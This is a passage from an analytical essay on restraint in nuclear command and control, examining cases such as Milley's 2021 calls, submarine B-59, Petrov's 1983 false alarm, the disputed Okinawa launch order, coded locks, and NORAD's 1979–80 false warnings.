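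McKeon thought the president would probably tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to act. If the commander still refused, the president could replace the secretary or the commander, though McKeon thought this would be a constitutional crisis. A single general's refusal therefore only delays the order until the president finds someone willing to carry it out, but the delay might give advisers, the cabinet or Congress time to step in. With missiles already on the way there would be hardly any time, and Kehler accepted that the president's authority would then be almost absolute. He could still imagine circumstances in which he would have told people to stop and resolve a problem first.

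Nobody at the hearing could say exactly what standard an officer should apply. Senator Todd Young asked whether an order was illegal only if no reasonable person could think it proportionate. McKeon, a lawyer, knew of no such rule, and Kehler said he could not describe the standard off the top of his head. The witnesses also disagreed about whether a president would need the consent of Congress to start a war with North Korea, a question a commander might have to decide during a telephone call. McKeon thought the president would. Feaver, who is not a lawyer, thought that United Nations resolutions dating back to the Korean War might already supply some authority.

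Four days later General Hyten, who then held Kehler's old post, sounded more confident. He told the Halifax International Security Forum (2017) that if an order was illegal he would tell the president so, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. He added that officers train in the law of war every year and can go to prison for life for carrying out an unlawful order. The threat of prison gives officers a personal reason to refuse such an order, to weigh against the penalties for disobedience.

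Hyten's account depends on the president asking that question. A commentary published with the Halifax International Security Forum transcript points out that he left as much unresolved as Kehler had, including how often and how formally STRATCOM discusses such a case. His scenario also still ends in a strike, though a different and possibly smaller one. The legal duty does not protect against a lawful order that would be disastrous.

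Wellerstein recounts that people once counted on the secretary of defense to refuse to pass on a mad order. After William Perry, a former secretary, confirmed that a president could bypass the secretary, they began to count on the head of STRATCOM instead.

Making refusal easier also has risks. Rubio warned against "bunker lawyers" who disobey any order they dislike, and Kehler told the committee that conflicting signals could paralyse the forces at a critical moment. An enemy who expected American officers to argue might be less afraid of retaliation. These are fair objections to letting missile crews debate their orders, but they are weaker against letting one senior commander question an order when no attack is under way.

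### Schlesinger and Milley

Two senior officials tried informally to guard against a president, though neither could lawfully veto a nuclear order. Schlesinger, a civilian, reportedly instructed commanders to check before obeying Nixon. Whether this worked would have depended entirely on the commanders' willingness to keep a president waiting at a cabinet member's request.

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd of President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. He assured Li that the United States was stable and was not about to attack, as he had done the previous October. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, called Milley that day to ask what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley then met senior officers to go over the launch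 procedure. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that he told the officers to make sure he was involved, whatever orders they received. Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that he had only reviewed the existing process, had informed the acting secretary of defense, and had not tried to put himself in the chain of command.

Reminding officers to follow the normal procedure would not reduce the president's authority, because that procedure already brings the chairman into the emergency conference as an adviser. But if the officers understood that no order could go ahead without Milley, he had given himself a veto that no law provides.

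The calls had a sensible purpose, since the events of 1983 suggest how dangerous it can be when a nuclear power fears a surprise attack. Milley said he had coordinated them with civilian officials. But Woodward and Costa reported that in October he told Li he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. Warning an enemy of a lawful attack would betray the order, which is much harder to defend than questioning it.

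Whether such interference is restraint or a breach of civilian control depends mainly on who makes the final decision. An officer who asks the president to confirm an order, or says openly that it looks illegal, leaves the decision with the president. An official who secretly arranges for the order to need someone else's consent takes part of that decision away, which is a breach even if most people are later grateful for it. The Twenty-fifth Amendment gives the vice president and a majority of the cabinet a lawful way to transfer power from a president who can't do the job. That process is slow and politically difficult, so an official who fears a launch that night may feel there is no choice but to interfere. But officers who learn to attach private conditions to a president's orders could also attach them to an order to stand down.

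The order that senior people feared never came in either case. The cases are evidence that these people worried enough to act, but not that their arrangements would have worked.

### Cuba, October 1962

Commanders have also pushed for force when political leaders wanted to wait, as several generals did in August 1945 and the Joint Chiefs did over Cuba. After Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, most of the chiefs suspected a delaying tactic and still recommended a strike unless they saw clear proof that the Soviets were dismantling the sites. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, disagreed. The chiefs stayed within their role throughout, giving advice and obeying when Kennedy rejected it. Their expertise made them more confident in an attack, although they did not know about the Soviet short-range nuclear weapons.

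Soviet commanders in Cuba went further. On 27 October their radar operators tracked an American U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, over the island. Moscow had not authorised the commanders to shoot it down, and General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander there, could not be found. Two of his subordinates, Generals Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, feared that the plane would get away with photographs of Soviet positions, so they ordered the missile fired. It killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The Soviet defence minister told the generals only that they had been too hasty.

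Grechko and Garbuz, the generals in Cuba, had the kind of discretion that is supposed to make commanders a safeguard. They knew their forces, and when they could not reach their superior, they used their own judgment and fired. Groves, by contrast, claimed that he held back a bomb when he couldn't reach Marshall in August 1945.

Comparing them with Perroots and Minter suggests that the harm expected from waiting matters more than an officer's rank or wisdom. At Ramstein the Americans could wait another day and look again. In Cuba the plane would have been gone within minutes, and the generals could easily picture the harm of letting it leave with its photographs. A possible American air attack in reply was less immediate, and dealing with it was somebody else's responsibility.

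### What it costs to raise the question

A duty to refuse is useful only if officers can bear the consequences of refusing. An American dispute that began in 2025 suggests that those consequences have become more severe.

That autumn the armed forces were attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. Critics questioned whether it was lawful to kill suspected smugglers this way. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who commanded American forces in the region, announced in October that he would retire early. Newspapers reported that he had raised concerns about the strikes, but he gave no public reason for leaving, and the strikes continued.

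In November Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democratic members of Congress released a 90-second video addressed to the troops. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?* quotes Kelly as saying, "You can refuse illegal orders." The video came amid the boat strikes and the use of the National Guard in American cities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon attempt to reduce Mark Kelly’s retired military rank*. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called the video sedition, censured Kelly and moved to reduce his retired rank and pension.

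Kelly sued, and on 12 February 2026 Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment. He ruled that it violated Kelly's right to free speech and threatened the liberties of millions of other military retirees (Kunzelman and Cappelletti, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon from punishing Sen. Mark Kelly for call to resist*). The Pentagon appealed, and other lawmakers told the appeals court in the *Kelly v Hegseth Goodlander et al amicus brief* (2026) that they too had faced retribution for reminding troops of their duty. At the hearing on 7 May, two of the three judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*.

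A victory for Kelly would do little for officers who are still serving. The government relied on the Supreme Court's decision in the case of Captain Howard Levy, an Army doctor punished for statements he made while serving. According to Reason (2026), one judge pointed out that Kelly, unlike Levy, had never urged anyone to disobey a lawful order. The argument was about how far the limits on serving officers' speech extend to retired ones, not whether a particular strike was legal or what protection an officer would have after refusing to take part in it.

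In 2017, Hyten, then the serving head of STRATCOM, said in public that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. He later became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In 2025, Kelly, a retired officer, faced the loss of rank and pay for restating the rule behind Hyten's answer. The circumstances differed, since Kelly was a political opponent speaking to the troops about orders they might soon receive, while Hyten was answering a hypothetical question. But a serving officer deciding whether to ask for a legal opinion would have noticed what happened to Kelly. Torges observes that leaders often resist checks of this kind, which could in principle apply to machines as well as officers, because the leaders would have to approve limits on themselves.

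## The case that operators hold back

A president can replace a general who objects to an order, but operators are harder to bypass because somebody has to turn the key, load the torpedo or tell headquarters what the screen shows. Operators also know things that their superiors don't, such as whether an aircraft is firing at them or past them, and which of their instruments are unreliable. If the leader, the advisers and the generals have all made the same mistake, an operator is the last person who can notice it and stop.

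The bomber crew over Kokura held back only because a rule required them to see the target. The case that operators hold back must rest on people who used their own judgment, and the two most famous examples are both Soviet.

### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had spoken instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the boat. A captain could therefore fire in that case without asking Moscow.

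The Americans made that hard to judge. Their navy planned to signal submarines to surface by dropping four or five harmless explosive charges. The State Department told the Soviet Foreign Ministry about the procedure, but the submarine commanders say the message never reached them. John Peterson, who hunted B-59 from a destroyer, later acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different to the sailors below.

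By 27 October, the day Soviet generals in Cuba shot down the U-2, a group of warships led by the carrier *Randolph* had surrounded B-59. Valentin Savitsky captained the submarine. Ivan Maslennikov was its political officer, and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the four submarines' brigade, was also aboard.

Orlov, who headed the boat's radio-intercept team, gives the most vivid account in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. He describes about four hours of explosions close to the hull, with the batteries nearly flat, the temperature above 45°C and men fainting in the bad air. After one blast stronger than the rest, Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff, sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready. Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started. Then he consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, controlled his anger and decided to surface.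 Orlov doesn't record what either man advised.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the crisis later, after B-59 had surfaced in the dark to charge its batteries. He told the National Security Archive in 2012 that Savitsky came up to the conning tower, thought the Americans were attacking, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

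Arkhipov's only known public statement on the subject is a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he describes planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower, searchlights, and more than 300 cannon shells. He says a captain might have dived by instinct after the first burst, and nobody underwater would then have asked whether the plane had been firing at the boat or around it. As he tells it, the searchlights blinded the captain, who could not give any order, and once he could see again it was clear that the shells were going past. Arkhipov mentions nuclear weapons only when complaining about a newspaper headline, and he says nothing about his own role.

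These accounts conflict on important points. In Orlov's, the torpedo officer received the order while the boat was underwater. In Ketov's, Savitsky gave the order on the surface and it never got through. Savitsky may have called for the torpedo twice, but no witness says so.

None of the witnesses is ideal either. Orlov was not on the tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. Two more officers from B-59 later confirmed that Savitsky had ordered a dive and called for the torpedo, though neither saw the exchange between him and Arkhipov. Arkhipov did, but he was defending the navy against an article that he thought defamed its leaders, so he had a reason to leave out a captain's panic. Savitsky had died by then. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that they meant to keep it secret.

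Orlov describes a consultation, and neither he, Ketov nor Arkhipov mentions the vote with which Arkhipov saved the world in the popular version. The encyclopedia article *Soviet submarine B-59* says that Savitsky, Maslennikov and Arkhipov all had to agree before the boat could launch a nuclear weapon. It also reports that other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order to launch one.

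I think Savitsky probably called for the torpedo because he believed war had begun, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. I am much less sure that Savitsky would have fired it. In Orlov's account, Savitsky did much of the restraining himself, and other men would still have had to prepare the weapon. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov had time to speak only because someone was in the way on the stairs. We don't know what Maslennikov contributed.

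Arkhipov is also a doubtful example of an operator. He was there and could see what Moscow could not. But he was a brigade staff officer, equal in rank to Savitsky and, by the encyclopedia's account, senior to him, so he could contradict the captain in front of the crew. A young sailor might have understood the searchlights just as well without being able to call Savitsky back.

### The warning centre at Serpukhov-15

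Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a more ordinary operator, was the duty officer on the night of 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow for the satellites that watched American missile fields. The Soviet armed forces had formally accepted the satellite system only the previous December.

Shortly after midnight the computer reported a missile launch, then four more. A wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH", and the system rated the warning highly reliable, according to Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But they could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which showed no launch.

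Sunlight probably caused the satellite's false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were almost exactly in line at that moment. They suggest that high clouds over the base reflected far more infrared light into the sensor than its designers had allowed for, and that the reflection looked like the hot gas from a rocket. A Soviet commission reportedly concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, which is compatible with this explanation.

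Petrov didn't know any of this. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives three reasons for his doubt. Relations with the United States were bad, but a surprise attack still seemed unlikely. If the Americans did attack, they would not start with a handful of missiles. And the satellite system was new and known to raise false alarms.

The third of these is the best argument for having an experienced person at the post, because a leader looking at the same warning might not have known how immature the system was. The second depended on luck. If the clouds had produced two hundred false launches, the same reasoning would have led Petrov to conclude that the attack was real.

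Petrov could not have kept the alarm to himself, because the computer passed it up the chain automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff. He told the next command post that in his assessment it was false. Forden and colleagues infer from his later account that the General Staff was already calling him for more information, so he was advising people who knew about the warning and wanted his assessment. People often get this wrong. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, say that he "did not report", although they add that he called army headquarters about a malfunction.

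If he had told them the attack was real, the command post of the early-warning army and the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces would both have assessed the alarm. The duty officer at the General Staff would then have set up a conference call, probably with the Communist Party's general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone.

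Even if everyone on the call had believed the warning, their next step would have been a "preliminary command". This command allowed the forces to receive a launch order, which they physically could not do in peacetime, but did not itself launch any missiles. The General Staff would then have waited for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union planned to absorb a first strike before retaliating, partly because its radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough for a considered decision to launch before they landed.

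The preliminary command was still a serious step, because it also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Chatham House credits Petrov with calming a situation that could have led to this command. That is a large achievement, but well short of preventing a nuclear war single-handedly.

In a 2000 article, Podvig, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous" and acknowledged that the launch arrangements of the time were unclear. Podvig has since become more sceptical, finding no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to accept the alarm as real. He thinks they would have recognised it as false even without Petrov. His account relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no Soviet documents on such incidents exist. We also can't infer from a description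 of the procedure how frightened leaders would have behaved that autumn.

But an earlier false alarm supports him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, demonstrating the system to a visiting party official, ran the main computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. People further up the chain had caught an error made at the bottom before anyone began the procedure for retaliation.

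Petrov still deserves credit, since he didn't know how it would end and he contradicted a computer system the Soviet authorities were proud of. He gained little from it. Investigators examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted to make him a scapegoat for a system its makers had rushed into service.

### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

A third story would be the strongest if true, because its crews had nuclear missiles and an apparently valid order to launch them. John Bordne was an airman on Okinawa, the Japanese island then under American rule, where the Air Force had 32 Mace B nuclear cruise missiles. *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) gives the fullest version.

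Bordne says that in the early hours of 28 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, a major at the operations centre read out a routine radio message that ended with a coded instruction. All three parts of the code matched. Captain William Bassett, the senior launch officer on the shift, was suspicious because the forces were at DEFCON 2, one step below the highest alert, and he expected them to go to DEFCON 1 before any launch. Three of his four missiles also had targets outside Russia, which made no sense to the crew.

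Bassett pretended he hadn't heard the message clearly and asked for it again. The major repeated it unchanged. Meanwhile a lieutenant at another control centre, whose targets were all in Russia, had ordered his crew to go ahead with the launch. Bassett told a second officer at that site to send two armed airmen to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch without further authorisation. He then telephoned the major and demanded that he either raise the alert level or cancel the order, and the major cancelled it.

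Two inquiries give the story some support. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015) reports that a second veteran confirmed the story on condition of anonymity, and that Bordne based his unpublished memoir on a diary. Tovish interviewed Bordne for three hours, exchanged more than 50 emails with him and found him truthful wherever he could check. But Tovish, who ran a campaign against nuclear weapons, acknowledged that he had no definitive confirmation. Bordne heard only one end of the telephone calls, and Bassett died in 2011.

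Bruce Blair, a Princeton scholar of nuclear command, found the story plausible because he knew of similar mistakes. During the 1967 Middle East war, the crew of a nuclear-armed aircraft on a carrier received a real attack order instead of an exercise order. In the early 1970s, Strategic Air Command retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. But unlike Bordne's crew, who had only their suspicions, the crews in both cases had a procedural reason to stop, because the message failed a check of its codes or format.

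Other missile veterans don't believe him. Mindling, who worked on the same type of missile in Germany, left the story out of a book he co-wrote because he could not corroborate it. In *Near Nuclear Launch* (2025), he writes that he found no record that the Pacific air forces went to DEFCON 2, and that the missiles' readiness did not depend on the alert level anyway. He also says the crew could not have cracked open the 100-ton bay doors as Bordne describes. Carlo Croce, a launch officer on Okinawa from 1965, told him that crews had no launch keys and never knew their targets.

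In emails published by Perkins and Tritten (2015), a reporter for the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* says that veterans of Bordne's squadron had contacted him to say the claims were false. Joe Perkins, who ran an association of former missile crews, had asked members who might have known about such an event, and none believed it.

This evidence has gaps too. Mindling was never on Okinawa, and Croce arrived more than two years after the crisis, so the Air Force could have changed its procedures by then. If Bassett swore his men to silence, as Bordne says, that might explain why other veterans had heard nothing. But eight crews of seven men were supposedly on duty, and Bordne also describes an inquest and the major's court martial. That should have left more evidence than one named witness and one anonymous one. Croce's denial is the most damaging evidence, because if the crew could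 not read their targets, one of Bassett's main reasons for doubt disappears.

Mindling thinks that something unusual may have happened that night and that Bordne remembers it as bigger than it was. That seems the most reasonable view until a record of the court martial is found. Even if every detail is true, the story is mixed evidence that operators hold back. Bassett did, but the lieutenant was ready to fire four missiles, each roughly 70 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

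### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to join a launch crew for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based nuclear force. He asked how he could know that an order to launch was lawful and came from a sane president. As the journalist Ron Rosenbaum has recounted, the Air Force took him off the course. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. Hering appealed, but the Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. His military career ended, and he became a truck driver.

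Hering had asked the question that General Kehler later told senators an officer ought to ask. He had not refused an order, since nobody had given him one. Kehler's rank would have let him consult lawyers and the secretary of defense, whereas a missile officer can only check a message against a code.

The Air Force had a serious reason for its answer, since crews that debated their orders could weaken deterrence and would have no good evidence about the president's state of mind. But removing people who voice doubts means that the officers on duty when a questionable order arrives are those who had no such doubts or kept quiet about them.

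The main objection to relying on operators is that the armed forces organize nuclear work so that no one person's conscience can decide the outcome. They screen people, drill them until the procedure is a habit, and divide the job, as in the voting rule for missile squadrons. Mindling writes that in a genuine launch, the crews would have treated any attempt to prevent it as enemy action and met it with gunfire if necessary.

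Launch crews also know very little about their orders. By Croce's account, the launch crew on Okinawa received its targets only as settings to enter into the missile. An officer who doesn't know what the missile will hit, or why the order came, can't apply the legal tests of proportionality and necessity. A refusal would then be close to a guess and could just as easily stop a justified order as a criminal one.

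### Doubting a warning and refusing an order

Petrov held back because he thought no American missiles were coming, not because he had decided to spare the United States. In Ketov's version of events on the tower of B-59, Arkhipov told Savitsky that the Americans were signalling, not that it would be wrong to sink them. Petrov and Arkhipov were both correcting a factual mistake. Like their superiors, they wanted to avoid starting a nuclear war by accident.

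An operator who refuses an order accepts that it is real, and perhaps that the attack is too, but still will not act. Neither Soviet case shows this. If Bordne is right, Bassett came a little closer by delaying an order whose codes had matched. But he delayed because he suspected an error, and he kept his Russian-targeted missile ready in case the order was genuine. He also offered to accept a rise to DEFCON 1 as confirmation, which suggests that he would then have launched.

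Nazir and Imtiaz blur this distinction when they write that Petrov "observed the nuclear taboo". A taboo on nuclear weapons would matter to someone who could fire them and believed there was a reason to. Petrov had no weapon, and he believed the alarm was a malfunction. His example is good evidence that an operator can catch a machine's error, but we can't infer from it what he would have done if the attack had been real and he had controlled a missile.

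One little-known incident suggests that operators may be quite good at catching errors. In the mid-1970s a technical fault automatically sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one, a division-level centre, put its unit on alert. Podvig reports that all the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow it. This is closer to a measurement than any of the famous stories, because many centres received the same false order at about the same time. But the order was to raise readiness, not to launch, and officers may be more or less likely to obey an order to kill.

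Podvig also explains why Soviet operators readily doubted the warnings. They widely regarded their warning equipment as unreliable, so they tended to read strange signals as faults. They also expected that a nuclear war, if it came, would follow a long crisis. The same habits could have led them to dismiss a real attack, and they would have been less ready to question equipment that had never failed.

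Launch drills do not reliably show how many crews would refuse to launch. A crew that turns its keys in a simulator knows that no missile will fly, so a perfect score shows mainly that the crew has learned the procedure. A test that the crew believed to be real would be more informative. But the Air Force would probably remove anyone who refused, as it removed Hering, and the remaining force would be more obedient than the one tested.

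## The case that locks, delay and luck did the work

Some of the restraint in these cases probably made no difference to the outcome. Truman halted the atomic bombing of Japan when no third bomb was ready to drop, and Petrov's superiors would probably have recognised the false alarm without him. A sceptic could go further and say that no rank deserves much credit for the absence of nuclear attacks since Nagasaki. On this view, the main reasons were locks that kept the weapons from people with no authority to use them, slow procedures that gave people time to find errors, and luck.

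### Coded locks and second people

The coded lock was developed because American officials worried that allies might use American nuclear bombs without permission. Around 1960, American inspectors visited NATO airfields in Germany and Turkey and found planes ready for take-off, loaded with nuclear bombs and with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if a pilot tried to leave without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

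The permissive action link, the lock that followed, keeps a weapon from arming or firing until someone enters an authorised code, according to U.S. Air Force doctrine. The earliest were three-digit combination locks. Later ones take up to 12 digits and disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass the lock. A thief or a rogue officer can therefore have the bomb but be unable to use it.

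The locks spread slowly. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, the defense secretary learned that many of the short-range weapons in Europe still had no locks. For years, the unlock code at American missile silos was reportedly eight zeros. The Navy mostly did without locks, partly because a submarine might lose contact with anyone who could send it a code.

Other devices guard against accidents. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter, describes a barrier around the firing system with two switches called strong links, each of which responds to only one unusual pattern of signals. A person has to supply the first pattern, which the weapon cannot store. The second comes from sensors that recognise the expected flight path. A weak link is a part that the weapon cannot detonate without and that fails early in a fire or crash. In 1961, before this design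 existed, a B-52 crash in North Carolina reportedly set off all but one of the safety mechanisms on one of the plane's bombs.

The two-person rule applies the same idea to people. Nobody may have access to a nuclear weapon on their own, and Department of Defense rules from 1996 required each person to know the task well enough to spot a wrong or unauthorised step.

Suppose each person would act without authority once in 1,000 chances. If two people have to act together and neither influences the other, the chance that both act is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If the second person goes along half the time when the first one acts, the chance is 1/1,000 × 1/2, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times as high. Even if the second person goes along only one time in ten, the chance is still one in 10,000.

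Weapon designers multiply probabilities in the same way. They assume that a single strong link will fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. The official limit for an accidental nuclear explosion is one in a million per accident, so they fit two links that work independently. It is harder to make people independent. For example, Sweeney and Ashworth were in the same plane, short of fuel, when they agreed to break the bombing rule over Nagasaki.

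The Pentagon tries to keep its safeguards separate. A Department of Defense directive bars anyone with Sigma 14 clearance, which covers ways of defeating the locks, from serving on two-person teams. Two AI checks built on one model would not be separate, so multiplying their chances of failure would also give the wrong answer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns more generally that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier safety reviews, such as that engineers can test a system adequately.

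A second person also makes it more likely that a valid order will fail. If each of the two would wrongly refuse one valid order in 1,000, the chance that at least one refuses is about one in 500. This illustrates Feaver's always/never dilemma. He distinguishes between assertive control, in which civilians withhold from officers the ability to use the weapons, and delegative control, in which officers have that ability and civilians trust them with it. Assertive control protects better against unauthorised use, while delegative control gives more assurance that the forces can respond after an attack on the capital.

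The best reply to Feaver is that a good device can ease the conflict between safety and readiness. The armed forces resisted coded locks at first, and the Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both. They later accepted the locks, partly because locked weapons were safer to scatter in a crisis, and scattered weapons were harder for an enemy to destroy. But locks can't remove the conflict entirely, because somebody must release the codes before the weapons can be used. An article in War on the Rocks argues that no command system can combine the flexibility that war demands with tight control of nuclear weapons.

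Locks can explain why nobody fired nuclear weapons without authority, but not why Truman held back in Korea or Kennedy over Cuba, since both presidents could have had the weapons unlocked or handed over to the military.

### November 1979: a test on the live screens

Delay may better explain restraint at the warning links, where people had to decide within minutes whether an attack was real. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Later National Security Archive postings put the number of missiles at 1,400.

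*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), by Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, forwards an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. A display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The duty officer at the Pentagon command centre called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior officers but not the president. Meanwhile, staff at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, compared the warning with data that reached them directly from the sensors. Within 60 seconds they had noticed that the two did not match. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars that should have seen the missiles had detected nothing.

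Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD made its assessment eight minutes after the data appeared, and that the false data lasted three minutes. The six- and eight-minute figures may cover different intervals. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert.

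Staff were using software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. In a 1980 letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander said that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

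### June 1980: random twos

The next alarms lasted longer, although the data were less convincing. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the number jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still sent its bomber and tanker crews to their planes to start the engines, as it routinely did even when a warning was ambiguous.

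The display cleared and the crews shut down their engines. Six minutes after the first warning, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200, then 220 that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon duty officer called a conference and later raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference, which ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The two senators explain the higher conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That explanation is generous, because NORAD had judged the data false several minutes before the Pentagon escalated, according to Budura's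 chronology in the NORAD staff paper *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The conference also triggered a procedure in which the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. By the senators' account, this happened after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Three days later, NORAD was running its computers in the same arrangement to find the fault when false missiles appeared again. SAC's displays showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate command centre's showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again. The Pentagon called a lower-level conference two minutes after the first display, NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the data, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

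Engineers traced both alarms to a faulty chip, worth 46 cents, in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other posts. NORAD constantly sent those posts filler messages to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

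People recognised the error because engineers had given them a second source of data and because they had a few minutes to look at it, so Brown was only partly right to credit "human safeguards" with preventing a crisis. Bruce Blair argued that the time for such checks was shrinking, because in the late 1970s American planners made it a regular option to launch before the enemy's missiles landed.

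Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, tells a story that shows how much depended on the second source. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say the other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but the hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 better. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so some details may be exaggerated.

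No president took part in any of these conferences. The closest evidence of what Carter would have done is an October 1977 drill in which he joined a simulated attack conference and, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive, may have authorised a retaliatory launch. A drill is weak evidence about a real decision, but together with Brzezinski's reaction, it suggests that comparing sensors mattered more than anyone's reluctance to retaliate.

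Official assessments of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, said that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be true, since the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter after the 1979 alarm that such errors carried "a tremendous danger". But GAO was mainly examining how NORAD bought computers and gave little support for its remark, so the senators' judgment deserves more weight on how close the forces came to a launch.

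### Safeguards that cause accidents

Scott Sagan concludes from these alarms that safeguards can create new risks, because they add parts and procedures that can fail in ways nobody foresaw. Safeguards can also make people less careful, because they assume somebody else is checking, or encourage leaders to run the system closer to its limits. He treats the failures of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", which are to be expected in any system with many closely connected parts. He also thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly.

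The alarms fit the first part of his argument well. In November 1979 the false attack came from software for testing the system. On 3 June it came from messages meant to show that the lines were working, and on 6 June from an attempt to find the fault. After 3 June NORAD also installed a program to catch a repeat of the error, but it failed to do so.

Defenders of the system can reply that another safeguard caught the error each time. Without the direct feeds from the sensors, the staff at SAC could only have compared their own screens with what NORAD told them. The organisation also learned, if slowly. NORAD built a separate site for testing, changed the filler message and gave its staff a display of what they were transmitting. Budura records a new rule that SAC should not alert its crews until NORAD expressed some confidence in the warning or the sensors confirmed it directly. This is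 a good argument that extra checks are useful, but Sagan's claim is that each one also adds risks, and the repairs came only after the alarms.

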